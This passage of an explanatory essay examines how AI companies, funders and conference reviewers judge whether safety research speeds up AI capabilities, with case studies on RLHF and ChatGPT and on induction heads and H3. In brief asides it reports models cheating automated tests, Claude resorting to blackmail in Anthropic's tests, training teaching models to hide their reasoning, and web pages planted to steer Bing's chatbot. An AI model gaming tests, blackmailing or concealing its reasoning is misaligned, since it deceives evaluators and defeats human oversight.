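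The same holds for research on stopping models from cheating. A model that learns to pass automated tests without solving the programming problem is a safety concern because it has learned to deceive its evaluators. It is also a bad product, so a company that finds a way to prevent the cheating has a strong commercial reason to keep the method secret.

If scalable oversight makes up a large share of safety research at AI companies, as proponents of this argument believe, then much of that research stays private by default. The research that works best is the most likely to stay private. Outsiders who study only the published methods would underestimate both how well companies can supervise their models and how much the unpublished work adds to capabilities. They may also spend months reinventing unpublished methods. A less careful developer might build an equally capable model without those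 safety methods.

A company under pressure to share its safety work has an incentive to do the opposite of safetywashing and call a safety method a capabilities method. It could truthfully say this about scalable oversight.

Self-driving car companies offer a precedent: Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that they were reluctant to share crash data, partly because safety knowledge gave them an edge over rivals. That knowledge has obvious market value because regulators and customers already demand safe self-driving cars. But the market value of preventing an AI catastrophe is much less clear, since a customer gains little by choosing a vendor that is slightly less likely to cause one.

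### Replies to the hoarding argument

Companies do publish safety work that can work against their interests. Anthropic reported that in its tests Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail, and sometimes contacted the authorities when it judged that a user was breaking the law. Many journalists then covered this as a scandal about Claude in particular. OpenAI published a warning that training can teach models to hide their reasoning, and DeepMind published a long account of its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence.

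These examples are good evidence against the claim that companies suppress whatever embarrasses them. They are weaker evidence that companies would publish useful training methods, because competitors can't copy anything useful from a report of blackmail. Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, is a better test because other developers could adopt it from Anthropic's paper. But Anthropic published that paper in 2022, before it sold a chatbot. It is harder to infer whether Anthropic would publish an equally useful method today, with shareholders and tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to protect.

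Another reply is that writing papers takes time. Turning an internal result into a paper can take weeks of extra experiments, followed by legal review. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to get it out. He was describing mainly practical work, for example on hate speech and on attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. The OpenAI employee in the online discussion said work goes unpublished because the company rewards people more for putting safeguards into products than for writing papers. Even proponents of the hoarding argument expect that most unpublished work stays that way because researchers lack time or the results are minor.

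Lack of time probably explains why most of these results go unpublished. It is a weaker explanation for important results, because a team that has made a large advance can usually find someone to write it up. Whether companies hoard those results is therefore less settled.

Review decisions cover only the work that staff write up. Staff who expect a refusal may not bother to write a draft, and outsiders cannot tell whether a team expected a refusal or was just too busy.

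### Releasing what the company has surpassed

Companies can also make the opposite mistake and release a paper too readily. Suppose the company in the invented example has replaced its truthfulness trick with a better one. The reviewer sees that the company no longer needs the old method, concludes that publication would give nothing away, and approves the paper.

One company's private baseline is the wrong standard for judging whether a method would advance the rest of the field. A method that makes training 10% more efficient is useless to a company that has surpassed it, but it could give each developer that lacks it up to about 19 days of algorithmic progress. The further ahead a company is, the more of its discarded methods will be new to others. A company that leads its smaller rivals by a year could publish everything it abandoned in that year, see no harm to itself, and speed up all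 of them.

Commercial interest only partly guards against this mistake. A reviewer will hesitate to help a close competitor, but helping a developer that is far behind does the company little harm. Companies also have a reason to publish. Zeki Data's researchers think that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for research-minded staff. A company that wants to keep such people has to let them publish something, and publishing a method it has already surpassed gives away the least.

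Outsiders would struggle to identify an actual case, since they would need to know what the company was using when it approved the paper. They may even take the approval as evidence that the method is harmless, because they assume a well-informed company would never give away a valuable one.

### What a company would have to disclose

A company that wants outsiders to believe its judgments could start by publishing yearly counts of the papers it approved, delayed and refused, with the reasons. The total alone would not help much. Suppose that an invented company reviewed 200 safety papers in a year and held back 50. Outsiders would learn more from a breakdown like this one:

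| Decision and stated reason | Papers | Median change in general score | Company uses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 150 | +0.2 | 20 |
| Held back: would advance capabilities | 15 | +2.6 | 13 |
| Held back: would help a competitor | 25 | +2.5 | 24 |
| Held back: reputation or legal risk | 10 | +0.1 | 0 |

The scores suggest that the reviewers can recognise a capability side effect, because the papers they held back for that reason had a much higher median side effect than the papers they released. But the papers held back for commercial reasons had almost the same median, so the scores can't show whether the reviewers gave the true reason for holding back each paper. The last column is more revealing, because it shows that the company uses 13 of the 15 methods that it said were too dangerous to publish because of their effect on capabilities.

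The counts should begin with finished projects instead of submitted drafts, or they will miss projects that staff never wrote up. They should also include who made each decision. If the communications department refused a paper and the recorded reason was the paper's effect on capabilities, readers would want to know why that department made that judgment.

Reviewers can think of a respectable reason after a decision, so they would need to write down their actual reason beforehand. To prove later that nobody has altered the record, the company could publish a hash of it on the same day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. It does not reveal the text, but changing one word of the document produces a different hash. Once the embargo ended, the company would publish the record, and anyone could recalculate the hash to check that it matches. This would stop reviewers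 from changing their reasons unnoticed, but not from writing false ones.

Some of this information is sensitive. If a company announced that a method for improving oversight had raised general scores by 2.6 points, competitors would know roughly where to look for a similar gain. Publishing yearly totals avoids most of that problem. But only someone with access to the company's records could check the individual decisions behind the totals, and companies have been wary of what such people might publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that the information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

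OpenAI says it usually removes secret details from outside evaluators' reports but lets the evaluators state when it has made large cuts, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. A company could let its own researchers do the same. For example, a paper might note that reviewers had removed a section on training and give their reason.

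For the papers it releases, the company could add a line saying whether it already uses the method or something better. In the invented example, that line would read "in use here for a year". The conference reviewer would then not have to guess whether the idea was new to at least one leading developer, and the company would not have to reveal how its version works.

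## Peer reviewers at conferences and journals

The conference reviewer for the invented paper on truthfulness suspects that its authors tuned the original model badly, so their method only seems to raise the reasoning scores. The reviewer has no ties to the foundation or the company, and can ask the authors to repeat the comparison with a better-tuned model. But if the gain is real, the conference doesn't ask the reviewer to judge whether it is a drawback.

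AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the most prestigious ones covering all of machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It explains that reviewers at these conferences judge papers on scientific merit. After publication, authors can expect others to cite them but cannot stop anyone from using their ideas.

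### What the conferences ask

In the guidance for the checklist that replaced the 2020 impact statements, the NeurIPS organisers told authors to mention any direct path to harm, such as the use of better generative models for disinformation. Authors did not need to mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster, even though such a general improvement in training is a clear example of a capability gain.

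NeurIPS added a Code of Ethics in 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) presented it as the result of several years' work. NeurIPS (2026) still requires its checklist but does not require a section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper.

A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can refer the paper to ethics reviewers. They comment, the authors may respond, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. The form lists eight kinds of major concern, including privacy, discrimination and environmental impact. The closest to a capability side effect is "safety and security", but the Code uses "safety" to mean whether someone could use the technology to hurt people.

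The three conferences gave their reviewers similar tasks for 2026:

| Conference | What reviewers assess | Where they can raise risks |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Quality, clarity, significance, originality | A question on limitations and an ethics referral |
| ICML | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality | A question on limitations and societal impact, and an ethics referral |
| ICLR | The problem, the motivation, the support for the claims, significance | A two-question report on breaches of the code of ethics |

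None of these venues asks whether a paper advances general capabilities as a side effect. ICML comes closest, but it treats such an advance as a merit, since its reviewers judge significance partly by whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". In its *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but authors can easily argue that a general speed-up of AI is too indirect to count. For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends an ethics statement only for papers that raise ethical questions. It suggests "potentially harmful insights" as a topic, so authors could discuss a side effect there, but only if they had already decided it was harmful.

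The ratings cover some of what a judge of side effects needs to know. Reviewers have to decide whether the reported gain is real to rate a paper's quality, and they compare the method with published work to rate its originality. NeurIPS also asks, under significance, whether others are likely to use the ideas. But reviewers give one set of ratings for the whole paper, so a high score for significance may reflect the drop in falsehoods, the rise in reasoning scores or both. No conference asks reviewers how soon someone else would have found the method.

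### When the paper is already public

Authors often post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. NeurIPS allows this so that they can date their work and share it quickly. ICML 2026 submissions were due on 28 January, and authors learned the decision on 30 April. If they posted a preprint on the day of the deadline, developers had 92 days to try the method before the decision. A developer that adopted it after a month of testing would have been using it for two months by then.

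Submitting a paper to ICLR amounts to publishing it. ICLR makes rejected papers public, and after the submission deadline it keeps even withdrawn papers on its website, with the authors' names, and lets nobody delete them. A reviewer who persuaded the authors that their paper was dangerous therefore could not get it taken offline.

Rejection can still slow adoption a little, because a rejected paper isn't presented at the conference and probably gets fewer readers. Reviewers can also persuade authors to add a warning or drop an exaggerated claim. Neither rejection nor these changes have much effect on a developer that has already read the preprint.

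### Who the reviewers are

Reviewers work quickly. ICLR gave them about three weeks for its 2026 conference, and ICML gave them four. Many are authors who have to review in return for submitting. For 2027, ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, and it has limited authors to 20 submissions each because rapid growth was straining the system. NeurIPS and ICLR may reject the papers of authors who review very badly, which should discourage careless reviews but does not give reviewers expertise they lack. Library Learning Space reports that ICML's organisers hid instructions in papers and caught reviewers who had broken the rules by letting AI models write their reviews.

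Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICLR may also skip the supplementary material, so they may not read an x-risk sheet or a table of general test scores in an appendix.

The people who best understand a paper often work on the same problem, so they may be competing with its authors. NeurIPS does not let people review a paper if they have recently shared an employer or written a research paper with one of its authors, but it does let rivals at other universities review it. If the review form asked about capability side effects, a rival could exaggerate them to get the paper rejected. A reviewer whose own method had the same side effect would have reason to play it down.

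Reviewers know little about the authors' interests, because all three conferences hide authors' names from them. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, programme chairs see the conflicts of interest that authors disclose, but reviewers normally do not. A reviewer may therefore not know whether a reassuring paragraph about side effects comes from a university or from a company that would profit from the method.

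Most reviewers also cannot see the leading developers' unpublished work. Some work for those developers, but the rules make it hard for them to use what they know. NeurIPS asks reviewers who call a paper unoriginal to provide references, and they cannot cite an employer's unpublished method. Submissions are confidential, so a university reviewer cannot ask a friend at a company whether a paper's idea is new. The conference could invite that friend as an extra reviewer, but the friend would still have to keep the employer's secrets.

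NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper merely because similar work had appeared since 1 March. This is fair to authors who had the same idea independently, but it lets reviewers mostly disregard useful evidence about acceleration. When several groups reach an idea within a few weeks, that is strong evidence that the method would soon have appeared without any one of them. NeurIPS expects authors to cite and discuss such work, so a reader who wants to estimate acceleration can start with the papers they list.

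### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge a random tenth of the submissions without knowing each other's decisions. For the 166 papers that stayed in the experiment, the results were:

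| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on about 64, so reviewing the papers reduced disagreement by only a third.

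In 2021, with more than five times as many submissions, the organisers repeated the experiment on 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again. Despite the conference's growth, its decisions were apparently about as arbitrary as before. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

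The same would happen with a verdict that reviewers rarely gave. Suppose two committees each found a serious capability side effect in 10% of papers. If they chose papers at random, they would disagree on 18% of them. If careful reading again reduced that disagreement by a third, they would still disagree on 12%. Of every 10 papers one committee flagged, the other would clear about six.

Reviewers may judge a paper's effect on capabilities less reliably than its quality. They have practice in judging quality, and most of the evidence for it is in the manuscript. To judge the effect on capabilities, they would also need to know about unpublished methods, results at full scale and what other groups were about to publish. In *TASTE*, safety researchers who compared proposals before any discussion agreed only slightly more often than chance. A large measured gain would be easier to agree on,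 because every reviewer could see the same number.

Peer reviewers also have a poor record of predicting which papers will be influential. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 submissions and found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations don't capture companies' unpublicized use of a paper, but the result still gives little reason to trust reviewers to identify the few papers that developers will use.

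For their 2026 experiment, the NeurIPS organisers plan to let each reviewer use an approved AI model on some papers but not on others. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about such help. From 35,209 ICLR submissions, it selected papers whose reviewers largely agreed on whether the methods were sound, turned them into 1,099 proposals without results, and asked 12 AI models to judge them. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals from papers with low soundness scores. When told to be strict, they approved only 20% of those, but also rejected nearly two thirds of the sound ones.

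The models in that test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, and the ICLR reviewers had seen the full papers. But the models also approved about 65% of the proposals that human experts had judged unsound after reading the same limited text. An AI reviewer's verdict on side effects might likewise depend heavily on how strict the conference told it to be.

### What reviewers can do

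Peer reviewers do not need the authors' employer to approve their verdict. In the invented example, the company's own reviewer might want to release the paper for recruitment or hold it back from competitors. A conference reviewer from another institution has neither motive. Several people read each paper, so one may notice a weakness the others miss, even if they disagree about how much it matters.

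Reviewers can also ask for evidence while the authors still want a favorable review. ICLR lets reviewers request new experiments if these are limited in scope and help to check existing results. At NeurIPS, authors can report new results in their responses, although the decision is still based on the original submission. The reviewer of the truthfulness paper could ask the authors to tune the original model as carefully as their own and report general test scores for both. If the gain shrank from three points to 0.2, that would largely settle how much the method raises those scores.

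Authors have to answer a request like this within a short discussion period. ICLR's public discussion for 2027 lasted two weeks, from 29 October to 11 November, which is long enough to run general tests on a small model but not to train a large one. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing power for big experiments. Reviewers can therefore improve the evidence on the measured effect much more easily than the evidence on scale.

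Peer reviewers also leave a written record. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and ICLR publishes the reviews of all submissions. During ICLR's discussion period, anyone who logs in can comment under their own name. Someone who thinks a safety method would mainly help capabilities can say so, and the authors can reply publicly. Years later, other researchers could compare those predictions with what happened. Internal reviews at companies seldom leave a record that outsiders can check.

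### Controlled review at NeurIPS

A proposal from May 2026 would let reviewers see some of the evidence that companies keep secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. These are claims that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, that its safeguards are adequate, or that it falls below some threshold of danger. Developers often publish a score but withhold the test questions, the scoring rules or the reasons for the threshold.

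Vishwarupe and colleagues would add five questions to the NeurIPS checklist. Authors who make such a claim would have to describe the system they tested, the test conditions and the uncertainty in their results. They would also choose one of three tiers of disclosure for each claim:

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | As much as the evidence supports |
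| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Context only, not that the model is safe to release |

Authors could therefore keep dangerous material secret, but they would have to claim less. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so that a company could not call its test questions dangerous just to avoid scrutiny.

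For the controlled tier, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people, mainly academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with an author in the past five years or had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation in the past two. The evidence would stay with a host that already handles sensitive material, such as a government institute, an independent evaluator like METR or a secure university laboratory. The host would know who the authors were, but the panel would not. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supports the claim.

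Vishwarupe and colleagues expect objections from industry, whose companies could stop submitting to NeurIPS and publish on their own websites instead. The researchers reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence. The strength of this reply depends on how much a company needs a conference's approval, and the largest developers already get plenty of attention for their own reports.

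The proposal covers claims that a model is safe, not capability side effects. It leaves out benchmark scores unless authors use them to argue that a model is safe. A small university experiment like the truthfulness paper would probably fall outside it. But NeurIPS could adapt the procedure for papers by company researchers. The panel could compare a new method with the company's private baseline and report only whether the company already had something as good.

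Checking whether AI companies already know a method would be harder for university papers, because the relevant secrets belong to companies that have no part in the submission. A company would have to open its records to help judge someone else's work, and would gain little from it. Even a willing company could show only that it already knew the method, not that its competitors did.

Panel time is also limited. The trial would cover at most five papers in each review cycle, with 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. At 50 hours each, 100 safety papers would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year. NeurIPS would need a criterion for choosing which papers to send to the panel, and a large gain on general tests would be a sensible one.

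### The Alignment Journal

Philanthropists are funding the Alignment Journal, a new journal for AI alignment that is meant to avoid some faults of conference review. Its founders planned to pay and credit reviewers and to aim for publication about a month after submission. Reviewers would write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining its main contribution, its intended readers and its caveats. AI tools would help with tasks such as finding errors and suggesting reviewers.

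The journal initially focuses on foundational work, such as theories of how AI agents behave and formal safety proofs, along with experiments that inform them. Conferences tend to serve such work poorly, partly because it may not improve a score on any well-known benchmark. The founders want reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound and whether it deepens understanding. They also plan an ethics review for demonstrable, immediate harms, but do not think an academic journal can assess a paper's long-term effects with much confidence.

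The journal's criteria therefore do not include capability side effects. A paper that brought a capability forward by six months would not normally cause demonstrable, immediate harm, so the ethics review would be unlikely to catch it. The reviewers' guide would be a natural place to mention a side effect as a caveat, and a paid reviewer might have time to look for one. But much of the work the journal wants is theoretical, and a theorem has no before-and-after scores on general tests to compare. Its effect on capabilities would depend on methods that someone might later build from it.

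## Two past disputes over capability side effects

People rarely check old judgments about a paper's effect on capabilities. Two disputes are old enough for a partial check. One is about RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and the other is about an interpretability finding that influenced a new kind of language model.

### What RLHF did to GPT-3

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, one such model, into InstructGPT, which is trained to do what users ask.

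About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is supervised training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

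σ(*r*_A − *r*_B),

where σ is an S-shaped function, as before. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the model to give answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised version.

On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the last step of training. Later that year, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring both safety and capabilities. A judge who used these tests to do so would have seen a gain in safety and a small loss in capabilities.

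But the public tests covered little of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. In 85% of comparisons on customers' requests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF had made the model far more useful without raising those test scores, so the later argument about its side effects was mostly about money.

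### The $10 billion estimate

Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and left in early 2021. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he published a defence of the work. He argued that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' profits. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities by accident, since they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

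His main critic in the online discussion thought the effect was much larger. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of this to RLHF, which the critic considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use.

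Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable and doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much. But the critic was counting all investment in AI, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, and guessed that the 2023 total was $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree.

The critic also estimated how much of the total could depend on a single product. Annual investment might vary by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount.

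Christiano had objected that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the whole. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, and the effects themselves do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because

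100 × 10² = 100².

The estimate of total investment was the weaker part of the calculation. Another participant worked out that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could employ about 55,000 people on AI. That seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The participant guessed instead that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined, so $10 billion would be 20% of the total.

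### From dollars to weeks

Christiano thought a 2–5% rise in total investment might bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic expected an unusually large share of the new money to go directly into building powerful AI instead of applications, so counted it three to five times as heavily as other AI spending. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, the critic raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

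No one had data for any of these conversions. The multiplier came from the critic's rough guess that a dollar spent on applications speeds up powerful AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at it.

Christiano argued that people had underestimated language models and would soon have noticed even without ChatGPT, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by about 15 weeks, and it probably accelerated AI by less, since progress depends on more than investment. The top of the critic's range would then be too high. But OpenAI had also used RLHF to train GPT-4, so this argument puts an upper bound only on the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not on the effect of RLHF.

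To get from one to the other, a judge has to know how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. The critic said at least half did. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He did not give a percentage, so the 10% in the table is an assumption.

| | Critic | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably agrees |
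| Acceleration from ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Share due to RLHF | At least half | 10% (assumed) |
| Acceleration from RLHF | At least 4–8 weeks | About 1–3 days |

The middle of the critic's range is about five times the middle of Christiano's for ChatGPT and about 24 times for RLHF. Most of that gap depends on whether supervised training would have worked nearly as well.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

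Ten months before the argument, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had published an experiment in which contractors preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version of the same model about 73% of the time. This suggests that RLHF helped, but InstructGPT had also received more human work. The supervised version learned from written answers to about 13,000 requests. InstructGPT started from that version and was then trained using rankings of answers to 33,000 requests. The experiment doesn't show how well the supervised version would have done if the contractors had spent all of that time writing more and better answers.

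Outsiders could also compare two models that OpenAI offered to developers: text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. The critic was more concerned with how well a company could stop a chatbot from saying something outrageous, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. A model can give good answers on average and still say outrageous things too often for a company to sell it.

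In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that insulted and threatened some users. The critic took this as evidence of RLHF's commercial value, supposing, on the basis of another commentator's guess, that Microsoft had used the next best method and ended up with a product that had no commercial future. One commenter replied that the problem was poor training, since the chatbot repeated itself in a way that two earlier models without RLHF did not. The critic found this plausible but was sceptical enough to suggest a bet. Another commenter pointed out that the chatbot read search results, and that users were deliberately planting web pages to influence it.

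None of them had seen Microsoft's training records, and the chatbot's behaviour fit all of these explanations. OpenAI could have tested the question much more directly by training one copy of the model underlying ChatGPT with RLHF and another with an equal amount of supervised work, then giving both to testers who tried to make them misbehave. It would then have known whether the supervised copy was good enough to release, though not how investors would react.

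More than a year later, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI, gave a partial answer. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that one round of supervised training on human-written answers would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's own answers, a developer could have got "pretty close", but this would have been "non-trivial". His view falls between the two positions. He also said that the repeated process looks a bit more like reinforcement learning, so his substitute for RLHF partly resembles it. Someone would still have to guess how many months the non-trivial work would have taken to turn his answer into an estimate of acceleration.

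### What each judge could have known about RLHF

**The funder** would have had to judge RLHF earliest and with the least evidence. OpenAI funded the work from its own budget. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in a deal that gave the foundation's chief executive a seat on OpenAI's board. It hoped to improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, so it was judging the organisation rather than a proposal for RLHF. A funder who read such a proposal in 2017 would have seen results on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano also helped to build a prototype with a language model that year, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A funder would probably have concluded from this evidence that the method was of little use for language models, and would have been wrong about scale and adoption.

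The authors knew much more by March 2022, because they had applied RLHF to GPT-3 at full size and customers were using the result. They could have answered the questions about measured effect and scale if they counted customers' preferences as well as public tests. They were more likely to be wrong about acceleration. The critic recalled that Christiano had once argued that if RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. Few were, but this turned out to be poor evidence that the method had little commercial value.

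Christiano was also wrong, by about a factor of 100, about the scale at which later safety methods would start to work. He had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as having AI models debate each other, to give interesting results on medium-sized versions of GPT-3. When he defended RLHF, he had been away from OpenAI for two years, so he too had to infer how his former colleagues had trained ChatGPT.

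OpenAI could have run the decisive comparison and would probably still have underestimated adoption, because its records could show how good the chatbot was but not how the public would react to it. Schulman told Patel that after staff saw early versions of GPT-4 in the second half of 2022, they forgot about chat for a while. After ChatGPT was released, the analysts who counted its users could not remember a consumer application that had grown faster.

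**Peer reviewers** at NeurIPS, which accepted Ouyang and colleagues' paper in 2022, could read its comparisons of the model with GPT-3 and with the supervised version. A reviewer who relied on the usual public tests would have misjudged the measured effect, because scores on those tests had mostly fallen or stayed the same while the model became much more useful.

Reviewers did have some evidence about acceleration. In 2021, other groups were already trying to make models follow instructions with two methods, FLAN and T0, which trained models on large collections of written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with their own versions of both, and contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time, so the earlier methods worked less well for OpenAI's customers.

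As a stricter test of whether others would have developed RLHF, the critic wanted an example of an RLHF team at another company whose members had not worked with Christiano or his colleagues. The critic didn't count Anthropic's RLHF team because many of the same people worked there. Christiano thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Neither of them could test what would have happened at OpenAI without Christiano, and the people who knew most about it were those who had worked with him.

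### Induction heads and the H3 paper

In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published an interpretability paper on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If the name "Amara Lindqvist" appears early in a text and "Amara" appears again, an induction head makes "Lindqvist" a more likely next word. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. Their paper explained how existing models work and did not propose a better one.

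Nine months later, a team based mainly at Stanford University published H3, a new architecture for language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention compares every word with every other word, so the computation it needs for a text of *n* words grows with *n*². H3 replaces most or all of the attention with state space models, which keep a running summary of the text, and its computation grows with *n* log *n*. Ignoring constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice, attention needs about 100 times as much computation as H3 for 1,000 words and about 6,000 times as much for 100,000 words.

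Earlier state space models were poor at recalling specific details from a text. The H3 paper showed this weakness with two small artificial tests, one based on induction heads and one on associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of symbols and later has to complete a pair. The team then designed H3 to pass both tests. To explain how attention solves the recall task, the paper sketched a small transformer and credited the idea to Anthropic's paper. The acknowledgements in Hyena, a follow-up to H3, go further, saying that the work would not have been possible without earlier research, including the work on induction heads.

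Some safety researchers saw H3 as the first concrete case of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. One argued that any interpretability advance can serve either safety or capabilities, and that capabilities will usually benefit more because more people work on them and the problems are easier. Someone replied that if capabilities problems are easier because there are many ways to solve them, one more way may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could matter much more. This point is about acceleration, and it would apply to H3 if there were already other ways to process long texts efficiently.

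Other researchers replied that no interpretability finding had improved a leading model. Researchers often propose adding structure to neural networks, and nearly all such ideas lose their advantage as models grow. Attention is one of the few exceptions. The researcher who made this argument conceded that, because successes are so rare, each failure is only weak evidence about the next idea, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

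In a later discussion, a participant compared interpretability research to a good linear algebra textbook, which may improve many researchers' thinking without producing any particular result. Another doubted that interpretability had helped capabilities researchers much in this way and thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere, but could not say much about the details. A sceptic asked how anyone could be sure they would hear about it if interpretability had contributed to a company's training methods, a question nobody in a public discussion could answer.

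### What became of H3's ideas

H3 did not become a standard part of commercial models, but related designs have done much better. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model that can selectively retain parts of a text. They also used a test based on induction heads, which Mamba passed on sequences of about a million symbols after training on sequences of 256.

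Developers have since combined Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers. The H3 team had already found that a small model with just two attention layers could beat an ordinary transformer. The newer hybrids include AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large (2024), with 398 billion parameters, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS (2025), with 560 billion. IBM's Granite 4.0 models (2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, first released in December 2025, also use the combination.

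This changes part of the verdict. In 2023, a sceptic could reasonably expect H3's approach to fail in large models, as most new architectures do. It has since worked in models more than a hundred times the size of the largest H3 model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, and companies sell these larger models. But they are not the strongest models available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those contain similar layers.

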